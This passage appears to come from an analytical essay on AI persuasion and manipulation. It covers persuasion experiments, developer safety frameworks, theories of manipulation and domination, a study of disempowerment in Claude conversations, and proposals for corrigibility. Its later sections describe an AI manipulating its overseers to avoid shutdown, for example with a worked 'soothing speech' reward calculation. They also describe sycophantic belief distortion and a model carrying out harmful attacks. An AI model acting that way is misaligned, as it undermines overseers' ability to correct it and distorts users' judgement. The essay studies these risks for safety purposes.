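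Using more tactics didn't reliably make the model more influential. On public policy, it changed more opinions than the cards did, but about as many without the instructions to manipulate as with them. The instructions did help it strengthen people's existing opinions about investments and reverse their opinions about supplements. Without the instructions, the model was worse than the cards at strengthening opinions about supplements.

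Individual tactics also had mixed results. Participants were less likely to shift in the direction the model was pushing in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned other people or made participants doubt their surroundings. Akbulut and colleagues didn't correct these results for the number of comparisons they made. The direction of causation is also uncertain, since a model may appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting it.

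The eight tactics may not work very well, because people often notice an appeal to guilt and resent it. But that is no reassurance about the adviser that picks among true answers, because it would use none of the eight.

### From a short chat to a costly act

The experiments mostly measured average shifts in opinion among paid volunteers who had just focused on a topic for a few minutes. The worry about superintelligence is that it could get a chosen person to do something with serious consequences, such as getting an engineer to disable a safeguard, or that it could change a very large number of people over years.

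An average can hide differences between people. If a conversation shifts opinions by 13 points on average, everyone may have moved 13 points, or a quarter of them may have moved 52 and the rest not at all. In the second case, a system that needs one particular person's help will usually fail, but a system that can use anyone's help will soon find somebody. Suppose, for illustration, that a request has a 2 per cent chance of working on each of 100 officials. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one official agrees is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87 per cent. But about 98 officials would refuse, and any of them could report the request.

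How much people have to give up matters at least as much. Participants give up nothing by moving a slider, and giving 21p to a children's charity is a small sacrifice for something most people already approve of. Neither is much like betraying an employer. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work that found AI's effects on people's attitudes were unrelated to its effects on their actions, and that conversations full of information were less effective at prompting political action. In Google DeepMind's experiments, talking to the model made people more likely to stake money on an investment strategy, but had no clear effect on whether they gave up money in the policy and health tasks. In July 2026, a software maintainer refused to give in when an AI agent put real pressure on him.

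The longest follow-up of these conversations lasted ten months, so it can't show how people change over years. It also followed only a few short talks with a stranger, whereas an AI companion has a new conversation with its user every night. If ten conversations each added a lasting shift of 1.9 points, the total would be 19 points, but it might stay close to 1.9 if the later ones only repeated what the listener had heard before. No experiment has tested which is closer to the truth.

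It is hard to say whether the results overstate or understate the danger. The participants had agreed to listen, nobody argued the other side, and many had probably never thought hard about their topic. These conditions make persuasion easier than it would be with an engineer who has strong views about her safeguard. But the AI's task was also harder because it had no history with the participants, could use only text, and had only minutes.

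### Whether the trend will continue

People who expect AI to become far more persuasive can point to how quickly it has improved. Early systems were no more persuasive than people on average, and a debating system described in 2021 couldn't match professionals. Five years later, AI systems beat champions who had prepared for weeks. The AI moved people several points further than the champions did, which shows that top debaters were not close to the limit of what an argument can do in a quarter of an hour.

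*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply to a well-known sceptical essay, uses the history of chess as a parallel. Chess programs went from losing to experts to beating everyone, and people never caught up. The parallel is useful but incomplete, because a chess player has to answer every move, while someone who doesn't want to be persuaded can end the conversation. A program can also always beat a weak enough player, but there may be nothing that would get a particular engineer to disable a safeguard.

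In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without becoming anything like a separate species. They object to treating AI as a highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent entity. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, some of the essay's predictions about persuasion have already failed or soon will. The 2026 experiments refute any prediction that AI would fail to beat trained people at changing opinions by text. They didn't test, and so don't refute, the narrower claim that AI will be no better than trained people at getting others to act against their own interests.

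One reason for scepticism is that people are vigilant. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, for example, argues that we are much less gullible than we tend to think. The experiments give this idea mixed support. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less persuasion, and most of the shifts in opinion faded. But participants were bad at noticing false claims, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. A defender of Mercier's view could reply that people are vigilant only about things that matter to them, and that hardly anyone checks facts about a policy when nothing depends on the answer. If so, low-stakes experiments overstate how persuadable people are.

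Diminishing returns are another reason. If each tenfold increase in computing power adds 1.59 points, adding 10 points would take about two million times as much computing power. But the 1.59-point figure covers only the effect of size. A single update to GPT-4o added more than twice that in about seven months, without any known increase in size. Extending either trend to a superintelligence would take us far beyond the data. The rating scale also stops at 100, so measured gains must eventually shrink even if the system's power over people keeps growing in other ways.

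Sceptics can also say that persuaders in the real world have rivals. In an election, the other side replies, and a message's reach can matter more than its persuasiveness. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI could easily take over public opinion. It is less reassuring when a patient consults one trusted adviser in private, or a lonely user talks only to her AI companion.

The main uncertainty is whether persuasion is limited by the persuader's skill or by how far the listener can be moved. If the limit is mostly skill, a superintelligence could be much more persuasive than present systems. If most people can be moved only so far on important matters, even a system that predicted their responses perfectly would often fail to persuade them. Several experiments would help distinguish these possibilities.

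| Experiment | Result that would favour much stronger persuasion | Result that would favour the sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down each new generation of AI to human speed and length | It begins to beat coached experts | It keeps tying with them |
| Give the AI a year of each participant's conversations | Personalisation adds many points, and more in stronger models | It still adds about one point |
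| Have people talk to the same AI every week for a year | The shifts add up and last | They level off or fade |
| Ask participants for something that costs them a great deal | The AI keeps a clear lead over experts | Hardly anyone agrees, whoever asks |
| Let an equally strong AI argue the other side | Listeners still end up far from where they began | The two effects mostly cancel |

The fourth experiment is the most important and the hardest to run. Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers can't ethically cause participants real harm. They could test acts that are hard but do people good, such as giving up smoking, but many smokers already want to stop, so success would be weaker evidence about getting people to do what they think is wrong. Evidence about harmful acts may have to come from real incidents.

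### How developers treat the capability

AI companies publish frameworks that list the dangerous capabilities they test for and the precautions each one requires. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its list that September. The April version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes settings, if severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. The framework calls the threshold exploratory and gives no figure, so it is unclear whether a 13-point shift that mostly fades within a year would count as substantial.

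For models that reach the threshold, the framework recommends the same protection against theft as for models that could greatly assist cyberattacks. It advises against more expensive security because manipulation causes harm more slowly and society can defend itself. It classes manipulation as misuse, in which people use a model to manipulate others. A model that misled its testers without being asked to would fall, if anywhere, under a different threshold, for models that can evade basic oversight.

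OpenAI, by contrast, no longer tracks persuasion as a main risk. An early version of its framework listed it as one of four, along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models acting on their own, but the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped it. OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and if the harm would be either immediate or impossible to undo. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion didn't qualify and said it would rely instead on its rules for how models should behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, quoted in Fortune (2025), thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader question for society and regulators.

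OpenAI has a point, since propaganda usually does its damage slowly and a company can't fix public debate by itself. But persuasion can clearly be measured, and some of its possible harms would be hard to undo. If a system talked its reviewers into approving it, or officials into giving it powers they couldn't take back, the harm could be as lasting as any on OpenAI's list. The framework partly covers this risk by listing a model's ability to undermine its safeguards as a research subject. But testing whether a model sabotages code, for example, wouldn't show how easily it could persuade the people who read its test results.

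The company made this decision more than a year before the experiments with champion debaters appeared. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had begun to rewrite the framework, though mainly because of what its models can do in cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still applied the 2025 version. In October, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Rewrites Rulebook, 5 Core Values, Human Intent To Lead New Models*, OpenAI made human agency one of five core values for its models, meaning the models should help users make their own decisions. OpenAI admitted that its current models don't fully follow the new rules. Even if they did, the company would need to measure how persuasive a model could be, because somebody might remove its safeguards or its training might not have worked as intended.

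## Influence on whole societies

An influence can be too small to notice in any one person and still change what a country does. Suppose 10 million people are about to vote on selling the national water company, and all of them ask the same AI adviser about it. Without the adviser, each would have a 49.5 per cent chance of voting yes, so we would expect 4.95 million votes for the sale and 5.05 million against. If the adviser raises each person's chance by one percentage point, it changes 100,000 votes on average, and the sale goes ahead.

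No voter could show that their vote was among the 100,000. Even if the adviser turned nobody against the sale, a given yes voter has only about a 2 per cent chance (100,000 out of 5.05 million) of being someone who would otherwise have voted no. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so it wouldn't reveal the change either. Researchers could probably detect it by comparing 40,000 people who used the adviser with 40,000 who didn't, but they couldn't make that comparison if everyone used it.

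### Whether the adviser manipulated anyone

Suppose the adviser said only true things and merely put the arguments for the sale first. Nobody felt any pressure or ended up with a false belief, so voters have little to complain about under the pressure and trickery accounts. If manipulation is hidden influence, the adviser may have manipulated the people whose votes it changed, but nobody can identify any of them. Klenk's account avoids this problem because it allows that someone can act manipulatively without succeeding. If the adviser would have used any order that produced yes votes, whether or not that order showed people their reasons, it acted manipulatively towards all 10 million voters.

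Benn and Lazar (2022), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, discuss systems that analyse people's data to target them and shape their behaviour. They use the term "stochastic manipulation" for influence that probably won't change any particular person's behaviour but does change a group's. They think it doesn't seriously wrong the individuals. They argue that trying to manipulate someone and failing is nearly as wrong as succeeding. So if a successful attempt that had a 1 per cent chance of working were as wrong as one that was sure to work, the 99 in 100 such attempts that fail would be nearly as wrong too, which is hard to believe.

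This seems right about one person trying to influence another without knowing whether it will work. It is less convincing about a system that can predict with near certainty that it will change about 100,000 votes, but not whose. Someone who poisons a reservoir, knowing that about 100 of the 10 million people who drink from it will die, can't defend the act by saying that each person's risk was only one in 100,000.

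The people who voted no may have the strongest complaint. The adviser didn't change their votes, but they lost because of what it did to other people.

### One adviser for millions of people

Human persuaders also influence votes, but they tend to favour different sides. Suppose that 10,000 human advisers each talk to 1,000 voters, and that each adviser is equally likely to raise or lower those voters' chance of voting yes by one percentage point. Each adviser changes about 10 votes. If the advisers' leanings are independent, most of these changes cancel out, and the typical net effect is about 10 × √10,000 = 1,000 votes. A single AI adviser that shifted all 10 million voters by one point in the same direction would change about 100,000 votes.

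Real advisers aren't independent, because they read the same newspapers and attend the same universities. If 60 per cent of them leaned towards yes, the net effect would be 20,000 votes. For centuries, a second opinion didn't protect patients from being bled, because the other doctor believed in bleeding too. So the difference between many human advisers and one AI is a matter of degree, but it can be large. Using several AI systems may not help much if their makers trained them on similar text in similar ways.

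One advantage of a shared error is that a company can correct it everywhere at once, whereas persuading a whole profession to give up a mistaken treatment can take decades. But whoever can correct the adviser's leaning overnight has a great deal of power, because they can also give it a new one just as quickly.

### The power to influence everyone

Benn and Lazar think the better objection to automated influence is about power. They consider objections based on privacy, exploitation and manipulation, and distinguish two versions of each. The "interactional" version concerns what a system does to a particular person, while the "structural" version concerns how the whole practice distributes things like power and knowledge. They find the structural version stronger in all three cases, and conclude that the real problem is a crisis of legitimacy, because a few companies have acquired the ability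 to steer whole populations without authorisation.

Part of their case is that online advertising has little effect on most individuals. *Automated Influence and Value Collapse* also cites evidence about targeted advertising, against the argument that automated influence works on people in ways they can hardly control. We can infer little from this evidence about a superintelligence, which might influence individuals very effectively. But the structural complaint doesn't depend on the effects on individuals being weak, and it would presumably be more serious if they were strong.

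The complaint about power has a long history. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) draws on the Roman idea that a free person can choose as he wishes, within a standard range of choices, regardless of what anyone else wants him to do. In an interview with the magazine Persuasion, Pettit describes the Roman image of a slave with a kind and gentle master. The slave may do more or less what he likes, but he is still unfree because he acts by his master's permission, which the master could withdraw at any time. The master dominates the slave because he has unchecked power to interfere with him, even if the master never uses it.

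Not everyone agrees that the kindly master makes the slave less free. Boccacci (2023), in *Domination and Freedom*, defends the liberal view that such a master can leave the slave as free as before but makes that freedom less valuable. On either view, the master's good behaviour doesn't remove the problem.

A superintelligence might be able to talk nearly anyone into nearly anything, yet never do so. If it answered every question fairly, it would not count as manipulative under any of the accounts of manipulation. Its users would still resemble the slave, because they could make up their own minds only as long as it let them. If the system had no aims of its own, it would arguably be more like a dangerous river than a master, but anyone who could give it aims would then be in the master's position.

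Being able to interfere with someone can't be enough to dominate them. Your neighbours could overpower you if they all joined forces, but we don't usually say that they dominate you, partly because the police and the courts would probably stop them. A superintelligence that could manipulate anyone would be different, because most of our checks on power consist of people it could also manipulate, such as judges, inspectors and journalists.

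More importantly, we can't use the idea of domination to work out which uses of the power are wrong. Suppose two superintelligences are equally able to influence a town. One makes the residents as frightened of a coming flood as they ought to be, and they leave in time. The other invents a flood on election day to keep them from voting. The residents are equally subject to both systems, so they have the same complaint of domination against each. To explain why the second is much worse, we have to mention the lie, the misplaced fear or the lost votes. Domination also does little to explain the complaint of someone whose companion app makes her feel guilty at bedtime, if she could delete it whenever she liked, because her complaint is about how the app treats her.

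### Senses of disempowerment

In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, Bales (2024) separates several things people might mean when they say AI could disempower humanity. He starts with two kinds of power. Power over someone is the ability to get them to do things they wouldn't otherwise do. Power to do things is the ability to act in a broad range of ways. If one party gains illegitimate power over another, the other is worse off in that respect. But one party can gain power to do things without reducing anyone else's, as when a scientist who cures cancer becomes rich and her patients live longer.

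Bales then describes three forms of disempowerment:

- **Domination** is being under someone's illegitimate power. A basketball coach has power over a team that has agreed to it for its own benefit, but he doesn't dominate the players.
- **Incapacitation** is losing the ability to build a good life, for example because one can't get food or form friendships.
- **Disenfranchisement** is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

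These can come apart. People might live comfortably under AI systems that made all the important decisions, which would disenfranchise them without incapacitating them.

Manipulation is a way of exercising power over people, so it belongs most naturally with domination. It can also lead to incapacitation, as when an AI companion gradually draws someone away from her friends. Its relation to disenfranchisement is less clear. If a superintelligence manipulated voters for decades, people would still hold elections, and the results would still decide what governments did. Bales says that influencing civilisation by shaping people's beliefs and preferences isn't disenfranchisement, though it raises similar issues. Strictly speaking, he seems right, since the voters' choices still have an effect. But if the system could have produced the opposite result just as easily, their influence isn't worth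 much to them.

Bales also gives a reason to doubt that a superintelligence would seek power over people. A very weak system couldn't get that power, and a very strong one might not need it, because it could do people's work better itself and would have little to fear from them. Systems in between would then have the most reason to seek it. This makes manipulation by the most capable systems somewhat less worrying, but they might have to pass through the middle range first. The argument also doesn't apply to systems whose assigned task is to influence people.

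### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of disempowerment in people's everyday use of AI. By their definition, a conversation disempowers an individual to the extent that it makes her beliefs less accurate, her value judgements less her own, or her actions less in line with her values. Relying on an AI, or losing a skill because of it, counts only if it has one of these effects.

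The researchers, some of whom work at Anthropic, analysed about 1.5 million conversations that people had with the company's chatbot, Claude, between 12 and 19 December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest. Since a transcript rarely reveals a person's real values, the ratings mostly measure the potential for disempowerment. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

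| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 50 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 6,000 |

In a severe case of the first type, Claude might confirm a user's delusion that the government was plotting against her. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 this serious. The potential for distortion was concentrated in personal matters. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some type of distortion, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

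They also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, a user seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. In another 0.018 per cent, users had typically sent a message that Claude wrote for them and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates may well be higher, because users who regret something don't always go back and tell the chatbot.

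These figures are rough. They cover one company's product, and the company's own model did the rating. Its ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95 per cent of the time, but there were only four levels, so this is a fairly lenient test. The study also examined each conversation separately, so it could easily miss a change that took months. Among conversations that users had chosen to rate, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't say whether the cause was the models, the users or who chose to give ratings.

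Anthropic says that these users "are not being passively manipulated", because they ask Claude what to do and usually accept its answer. This matters because it means people can lose control of their decisions without anything pushing them. But people can still be manipulated by an influence they asked for, as Othello is when he demands that Iago tell him what he suspects.

A better test, based on the explanatory condition, is whether Claude gave such answers partly because earlier users had liked them. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential than to others. A model of the kind developers use to score replies in training also sometimes scored the riskier reply higher. These findings fit the suspicion that training on approval encourages this behaviour, but don't establish it.

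Claude most often risked distorting people's beliefs by agreeing with them too readily. Across a population, this would push people further toward the views they already held, rather than all in one direction. For example, half of its users might rate a proposal at 60 out of 100 and half at 40. If Claude's agreement moved everyone five points further from the middle, the gap between the groups would grow from 20 points to 30, but the average would stay at 50, so anyone who checked only the average would miss the effect.

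### Losing influence without anyone aiming at it

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose its influence even if no AI system ever sought power. It starts from the premise that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and most customers have money because they work. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, which limits how much damage it can do before it dies out.

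If AI systems could do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, the dependence would end. A company that insisted on human managers would lose business to one that didn't. A government that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies would have less reason to care what its citizens thought. People could still vote and organise, but Kulveit and colleagues expect each system to weaken the others. For example, companies that grew rich by replacing workers could spend some of the money to influence policy and public opinion.

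*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this argument and a similar one, noting that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. It is also uncertain how much people's influence depends on their work. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in many democracies are afraid to upset them. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners benefit from institutions that grew up when states needed nearly everyone. Countries that live largely on oil are perhaps the closest thing to a test, and the evidence from them is mixed. Several give their citizens generous benefits and little say in government, but Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has remained one.

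Manipulation could speed up this process by making it harder for people to agree on what to do about it. But the process doesn't require manipulation, so preventing AI systems from manipulating people wouldn't be enough to stop it. A company could replace its last human manager on the honest advice of an AI that correctly predicted higher profits. Still, if AI systems answered questions honestly, people could at least ask them whether the process was under way, and act on the answer while they still had the power to.

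## Whether a superintelligence can be built not to manipulate

People can act on an honest warning about an AI system only if they can still change it or switch it off. Researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts this kind of correction. An AI could avoid being shut down by disabling its off switch, but as Byrnes points out in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, it could also talk its overseers out of wanting to use the switch. It would then obey every order without really accepting correction, because it had chosen which orders they gave.

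So designers can't define corrigibility as obedience. They also can't forbid the system to influence its overseers at all, because sometimes the overseers will be about to make a mistake. If a hospital's engineers want to shut down an AI without realising that it runs the ventilators, it should tell them. Designers need to allow such warnings and rule out manipulation, so they need a way to tell the two apart. Alternatively, they could try to build a system that has nothing to gain by manipulating anyone.

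### Removing the incentive

A causal influence diagram shows what a system can affect and how those effects influence its reward. A square stands for the system's decision, a diamond for its reward, and other points for things in between, such as a user's tastes. Arrows run from causes to effects. In a diagram of the feed, one path runs directly from the choice of an item to the clicks it gets now. Another runs from that choice to the user's tastes, and then to her later clicks.

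*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses these diagrams to find incentives to influence people. Roughly, a system has an incentive to influence a user's tastes if controlling those tastes could change its reward. However capable the system is, it can have this incentive only if a path of arrows leads from its decision, through the user's tastes, to its reward.

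Suppose the feed can show a user either a calm item or an enraging one. The calm item gets 5 clicks now and doesn't change her tastes, so she clicks 5 times later. The enraging item gets 4 clicks now but gives her a taste for outrage, so she clicks 10 times later.

| Item | Clicks now | Clicks later | Ordinary total | Total at unchanged tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Enraging | 4 | 10 | 14 | 9 |

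A feed that maximises a user's total clicks will show her an enraging item instead of a calm one if the enraging item changes her tastes so that she clicks enough more later. Farquhar and colleagues propose a path-specific objective, which counts only the effects that reach the reward by paths the designers allow. Here, the feed would count later clicks as if her tastes had stayed the same. If the calm item gets 5 clicks immediately and the enraging item gets 4, and she would click 5 times later with unchanged tastes, the feed chooses the calm item because its total is 10 rather than 9.

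The designers didn't have to decide that outrage is bad. Designers often can't say what tastes or political views a person ought to have, and Farquhar and colleagues think it is better to remove any incentive to change them than to reward the system for producing the right ones. The feed can still plan ahead in other ways. If the calm item were so useful that the user visited more often and clicked 2 more times as a result, the designers could count those clicks and give the item a score of 12.

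The method could in principle protect overseers' judgement too. Suppose an AI receives a reward of 10 units if it keeps running, and its overseers have a 40 per cent chance of shutting it down. A soothing speech would cut that chance to 10 per cent, but preparing it would reduce the AI's reward by 1 unit. Ordinarily the AI would give the speech, because its expected reward is 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 with the speech and 0.6 × 10 = 6 without it. If the AI has to calculate its reward as if the speech left the overseers' minds unchanged, the expected reward with the speech falls to 6 − 1 = 5, which is less than 6, so the AI stays silent.

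Unfortunately, an honest warning about the ventilators would get the same score as the speech. The method removes the incentive to influence the overseers' decision by any means, including honest ones. Designers who want warnings would have to reward them separately, for example by scoring the AI on whether its reports are accurate and complete.

### Effects that nobody aimed at

If the enraging item in the example earned 6 clicks now instead of 4, it would score 6 + 5 = 11 even with no change in the user's tastes, and would beat the calm item. The feed would show it, and the user would still acquire a taste for outrage. The change in her tastes would be no part of why the feed chose the item, so by the explanatory condition the feed wouldn't have manipulated her into that taste, even though she would be just as angry as if it had.

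Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes a system safe only if the protected thing is "stable", meaning that influences not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves while many sides try to influence them. But they also note that the content a user finds most interesting might happen to radicalise him.

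The method was tested in a simulation where a recommender chose among ten types of article for ten types of user, and users became more interested in whatever they saw. Removing the incentive slowed the change in users' tastes but didn't stop it, with little loss of accuracy. Even choosing articles at random altered users' tastes somewhat, and accurate recommendations tend to alter them faster because they show users the same topics more often.

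A superintelligence could have much larger side effects. For example, a superintelligent adviser might make patients depend on it by being right every time they asked, even if it had no incentive to make them dependent.

The method also lets a system take advantage of changes it didn't cause. In another example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns it 1 point and the short one 10, but a person is blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes him into the river. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long route, but if he falls in by accident, it takes the short one. That seems fine in this example, but less so for a feed. A feed with a path-specific objective wouldn't make a calm user angry to get more clicks later, but if she was already angry when she arrived, it would show her whatever angry people click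 on.

Before any of this can work, designers have to decide which states to protect, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. They also have to divide a person's mind into parts that fit in a diagram, observe those parts at least roughly, and estimate what would have happened if one part had developed differently. In general, experiments can't provide that estimate when effects unfold over several steps, so designers would need a good simulation or further assumptions. Holding tastes fixed is also only one possible baseline, and it has the problems that any baseline has.

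Choosing what to protect is particularly hard in the adviser's case. If its designers protected all of a patient's beliefs, it would have no incentive to teach him anything. They could instead reward it for how well he understands the operation and ignore any effects that pass through his decision. This looks like the best way to use the method on an adviser, but they would need a better measure of his understanding than his own report, because an adviser can make someone feel well informed without informing him.

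### Other criteria for manipulation

Byrnes looks for a definition of manipulation that designers could build directly into an AI's goals, and rejects every candidate he finds. One, which Max Harms proposed as a stopgap, is to penalise an AI for any change it makes to people's values. When Byrnes objected that even plain facts can change values, Harms replied that he meant people's basic values, not their plans. The AI could tell someone that a shop was closed, which would change their plan to go there, but it shouldn't change how much they care about pigs by telling them intense stories about pigs' suffering. Byrnes studies a kind of AI whose motives would be loosely modelled on human ones, and he still doesn't know how to give it a goal that depends on this distinction. The penalty could also stop the AI from telling people things they would be glad to know, such as how pigs live.

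Another proposal is to have the AI aim at what people would conclude after ideal reflection. Byrnes doubts that such reflection has a definite result, and he questions whether an AI with this aim would be corrigible. It might believe that its overseers would want to keep it running if they thought about it for a thousand years, and so see talking them out of a shutdown today as helping them reach that conclusion sooner. He also has no idea what training would produce such an abstract goal.

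The most natural suggestion is that the AI should provide information and be indifferent to what people end up wanting, but Byrnes objects that a good teacher has to care whether the pupil understands. A commenter on his post suggested that the AI could aim for people to understand the evidence fully, without aiming at any conclusion. If they understood an argument and dismissed it out of prejudice, the AI would not press them further. This seems to me to describe a good adviser, but a system with its own aims could easily abuse the rule, because people who want to persuade us usually think we disagree only because we haven't fully understood.

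Some of the other candidates fail more clearly. Telling an AI to have as little impact as possible might deter it from changing people's goals, but it could also deter it from giving good advice, since both can have large effects. Abram Demski's "Vingean agency" identifies an agent as something whose results we can predict better than its actions, as when a novice expects a chess grandmaster to win without knowing how. Byrnes replies that someone whom an AI had brainwashed into wanting only paperclips would still be an agent in this sense if they made clever plans to get them.

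Jacob Cannell hopes that an AI will learn what it means to keep control of its own future and then want the same for us. But an AI that wanted only paperclips would resist manipulation simply because a change of goal would mean fewer paperclips. It wouldn't be trying to find out what it really wanted, as people often are, so it would learn little about our reasons for resisting manipulation from its own.

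Another commenter on the post describes a proposal from ARC, an AI safety research group, that avoids some of these objections. Roughly, the AI considers each action it could take and the future self you would become as a result. It takes an action only if those selves, on the whole, approve of it. Suppose it could show you any of 100 advertisements, and one is so persuasive that it would make you want a world full of paperclips. The self who had seen that ad would approve, but the other 99, told honestly what it would do to the world, would be horrified, so the AI wouldn't show it.

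This is better than asking you afterwards, when you might be grateful for having been brainwashed. But it works only if most of the possible actions leave your judgement intact. If 60 of the 100 advertisements would make you want paperclips, most of your future selves would approve. This becomes more likely as the system gets more persuasive. The result also depends on how the designers count and weigh the actions.

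### Whether an exact definition exists

Byrnes concludes that manipulation probably has no "True Name", or at least none that would help designers. The term, from the researcher John Wentworth, roughly means a definition precise enough to hold up when a capable system looks for ways around it. Byrnes's main reason is that the everyday concept depends on a mistaken picture of free will, which he expects an AI that understood people well to stop relying on. He compares this to the way the moon seems to follow us when we walk at night. NASA engineers have the same impression, but they don't use it to plan a flight. A superintelligence might likewise keep our idea of manipulation but plan with a better model of people that doesn't include it.

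He adds that we use the word "manipulation" partly to express disapproval. People who get good at influencing others usually call it counsel or inspiration, and he thinks an AI could do the same. It might sincerely want not to manipulate anyone, yet gradually shift people's norms towards what it wanted and regard this as helpful advice.

These arguments show how the concept could fail to restrain a system, but not that it has no exact version. One commenter pointed out that we can describe deception without mentioning free will: one party communicates falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give another party false beliefs, and the second party's resulting actions serve the first. Byrnes himself says that many everyday ideas about physics are partly wrong but have precise counterparts. So his case depends less on free will than on the failure of the definitions he has examined. That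 failure is good evidence that an exact definition is hard to find, but weaker evidence that none exists.

Wentworth thinks there probably is one, because any general intelligence would need it. He suggests that a mind solves a large problem by handing pieces of it to parts of itself, each with its own subgoal. A part could often do better at its subgoal by taking over the others. For example, the part in charge of drying a sweater could get the part in charge of looking nice this evening to work on the sweater instead. A mind whose parts were always doing this could hardly solve anything complicated. So a working mind must somehow keep its parts from manipulating each other, and Wentworth guesses that different minds would arrive at much the same solution. He admits that his argument doesn't show what the solution is.

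Byrnes answers that human minds, at least, don't have such separate parts. Someone drying a sweater before she goes out still has in mind that she wants to look nice, so she rejects a dryer hot enough to shrink it. Wentworth objects that people do get caught up in subgoals and forget what the subgoals were for. Byrnes agrees, but says that they notice the failure later and learn from it. The only lesson he draws for AI is the obvious one, that a system should keep its supervisor's wishes in mind and drop any plan that would offend the supervisor.

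Even if Wentworth is right, designers may need a different rule from the one that suits the parts of a mind. Those parts work for goals that the whole mind has already set, so it may be enough for them to leave each other's goals alone. But people are often still working out what they want, and welcome help with it. A rule that suited the parts of a mind might therefore resemble Harms's stopgap, which protects our values from change without identifying the changes we would be glad of.

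### Teaching the ordinary concept

Companies that build language models work without an exact definition of manipulation. Their models learn the ordinary concept from human writing, which has many jealous villains, pushy salesmen and letters to advice columns about controlling husbands. The companies then train the models to follow written norms. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new version of its norms for Claude, which it calls a constitution. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), the company uses the document directly in training, including to produce training data and rank responses.

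Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes manipulation as influencing people through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". On its own, this definition has the same problem as other accounts based on bypassing reason, because it depends on which means count as illegitimate. But the constitution also gives examples. Claude may share evidence, give arguments, and appeal to emotions or self-interest when this is accurate and relevant, but it may not offer bribes or exploit psychological weaknesses. A separate norm against deception covers technically true statements and selective emphasis that create a false impression, and another forbids hidden agendas. For a system that already has the ordinary concept of manipulation, such a list may work better than a single definition, because it draws on several accounts of manipulation and doesn't depend on any one of them being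 correct.

In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promised not to let its models be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or for undermining human autonomy. That promise mainly concerns what people do with the models. For the models' own conduct, OpenAI has said they should avoid "steering users with an agenda". The company has since revised the document. It calls the *Model Spec* a target and doesn't claim that its models already meet it perfectly.

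The adviser that picks among a thousand true answers to get a patient into surgery would probably break both companies' norms because it has a hidden agenda, even though it gives him only evidence and doesn't deceive him, since he ends up with an accurate picture. If it had no agenda, only a habit from training of choosing answers that led to surgery, it would be much less clear how the norms applied. Anthropic wants Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, partly because Claude talks to so many people that small nudges could have a large effect on society. But a model would have to know about its habit to follow that advice.

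### Influences that no human has met

Anthropic says it generally prefers broad principles to specific rules because models have to deal with situations nobody foresaw. Ordinary concepts can cover such situations. For example, killing someone with a newly invented poison is still murder. Similarly, a system that had learned why people object to manipulation might recognise a method as manipulation even if no human had ever used it.

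However, we all agree about the poisoner, whereas people who have thought hard about the adviser disagree about whether it manipulates anyone. Human writing may therefore not contain a settled answer for a model to learn. Training would still push the model towards some answer, perhaps the one its human raters happened to like, without anyone having deliberately chosen it.

A system could also understand the concept of manipulation perfectly and still manipulate people. Mythos 5 frequently carried out attacks that it said, when asked directly, would harm real people. A more capable system will probably be better at predicting which influences we would object to, and it could use that ability either to avoid them or to hide them from us.

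A further problem arises if the system influences the people whose judgements it learns from. Byrnes, who offers no view about language models, worries that any AI relying on human ideas of good and bad could gradually shift those ideas. Suppose people object to an influence only if it is more than 2 points stronger, on some scale, than what they are used to. If a system's influence grew by 1 point a year and people got used to each increase, they would never object. After 20 years, its influence would be 18 points above the most they would have accepted at the start.

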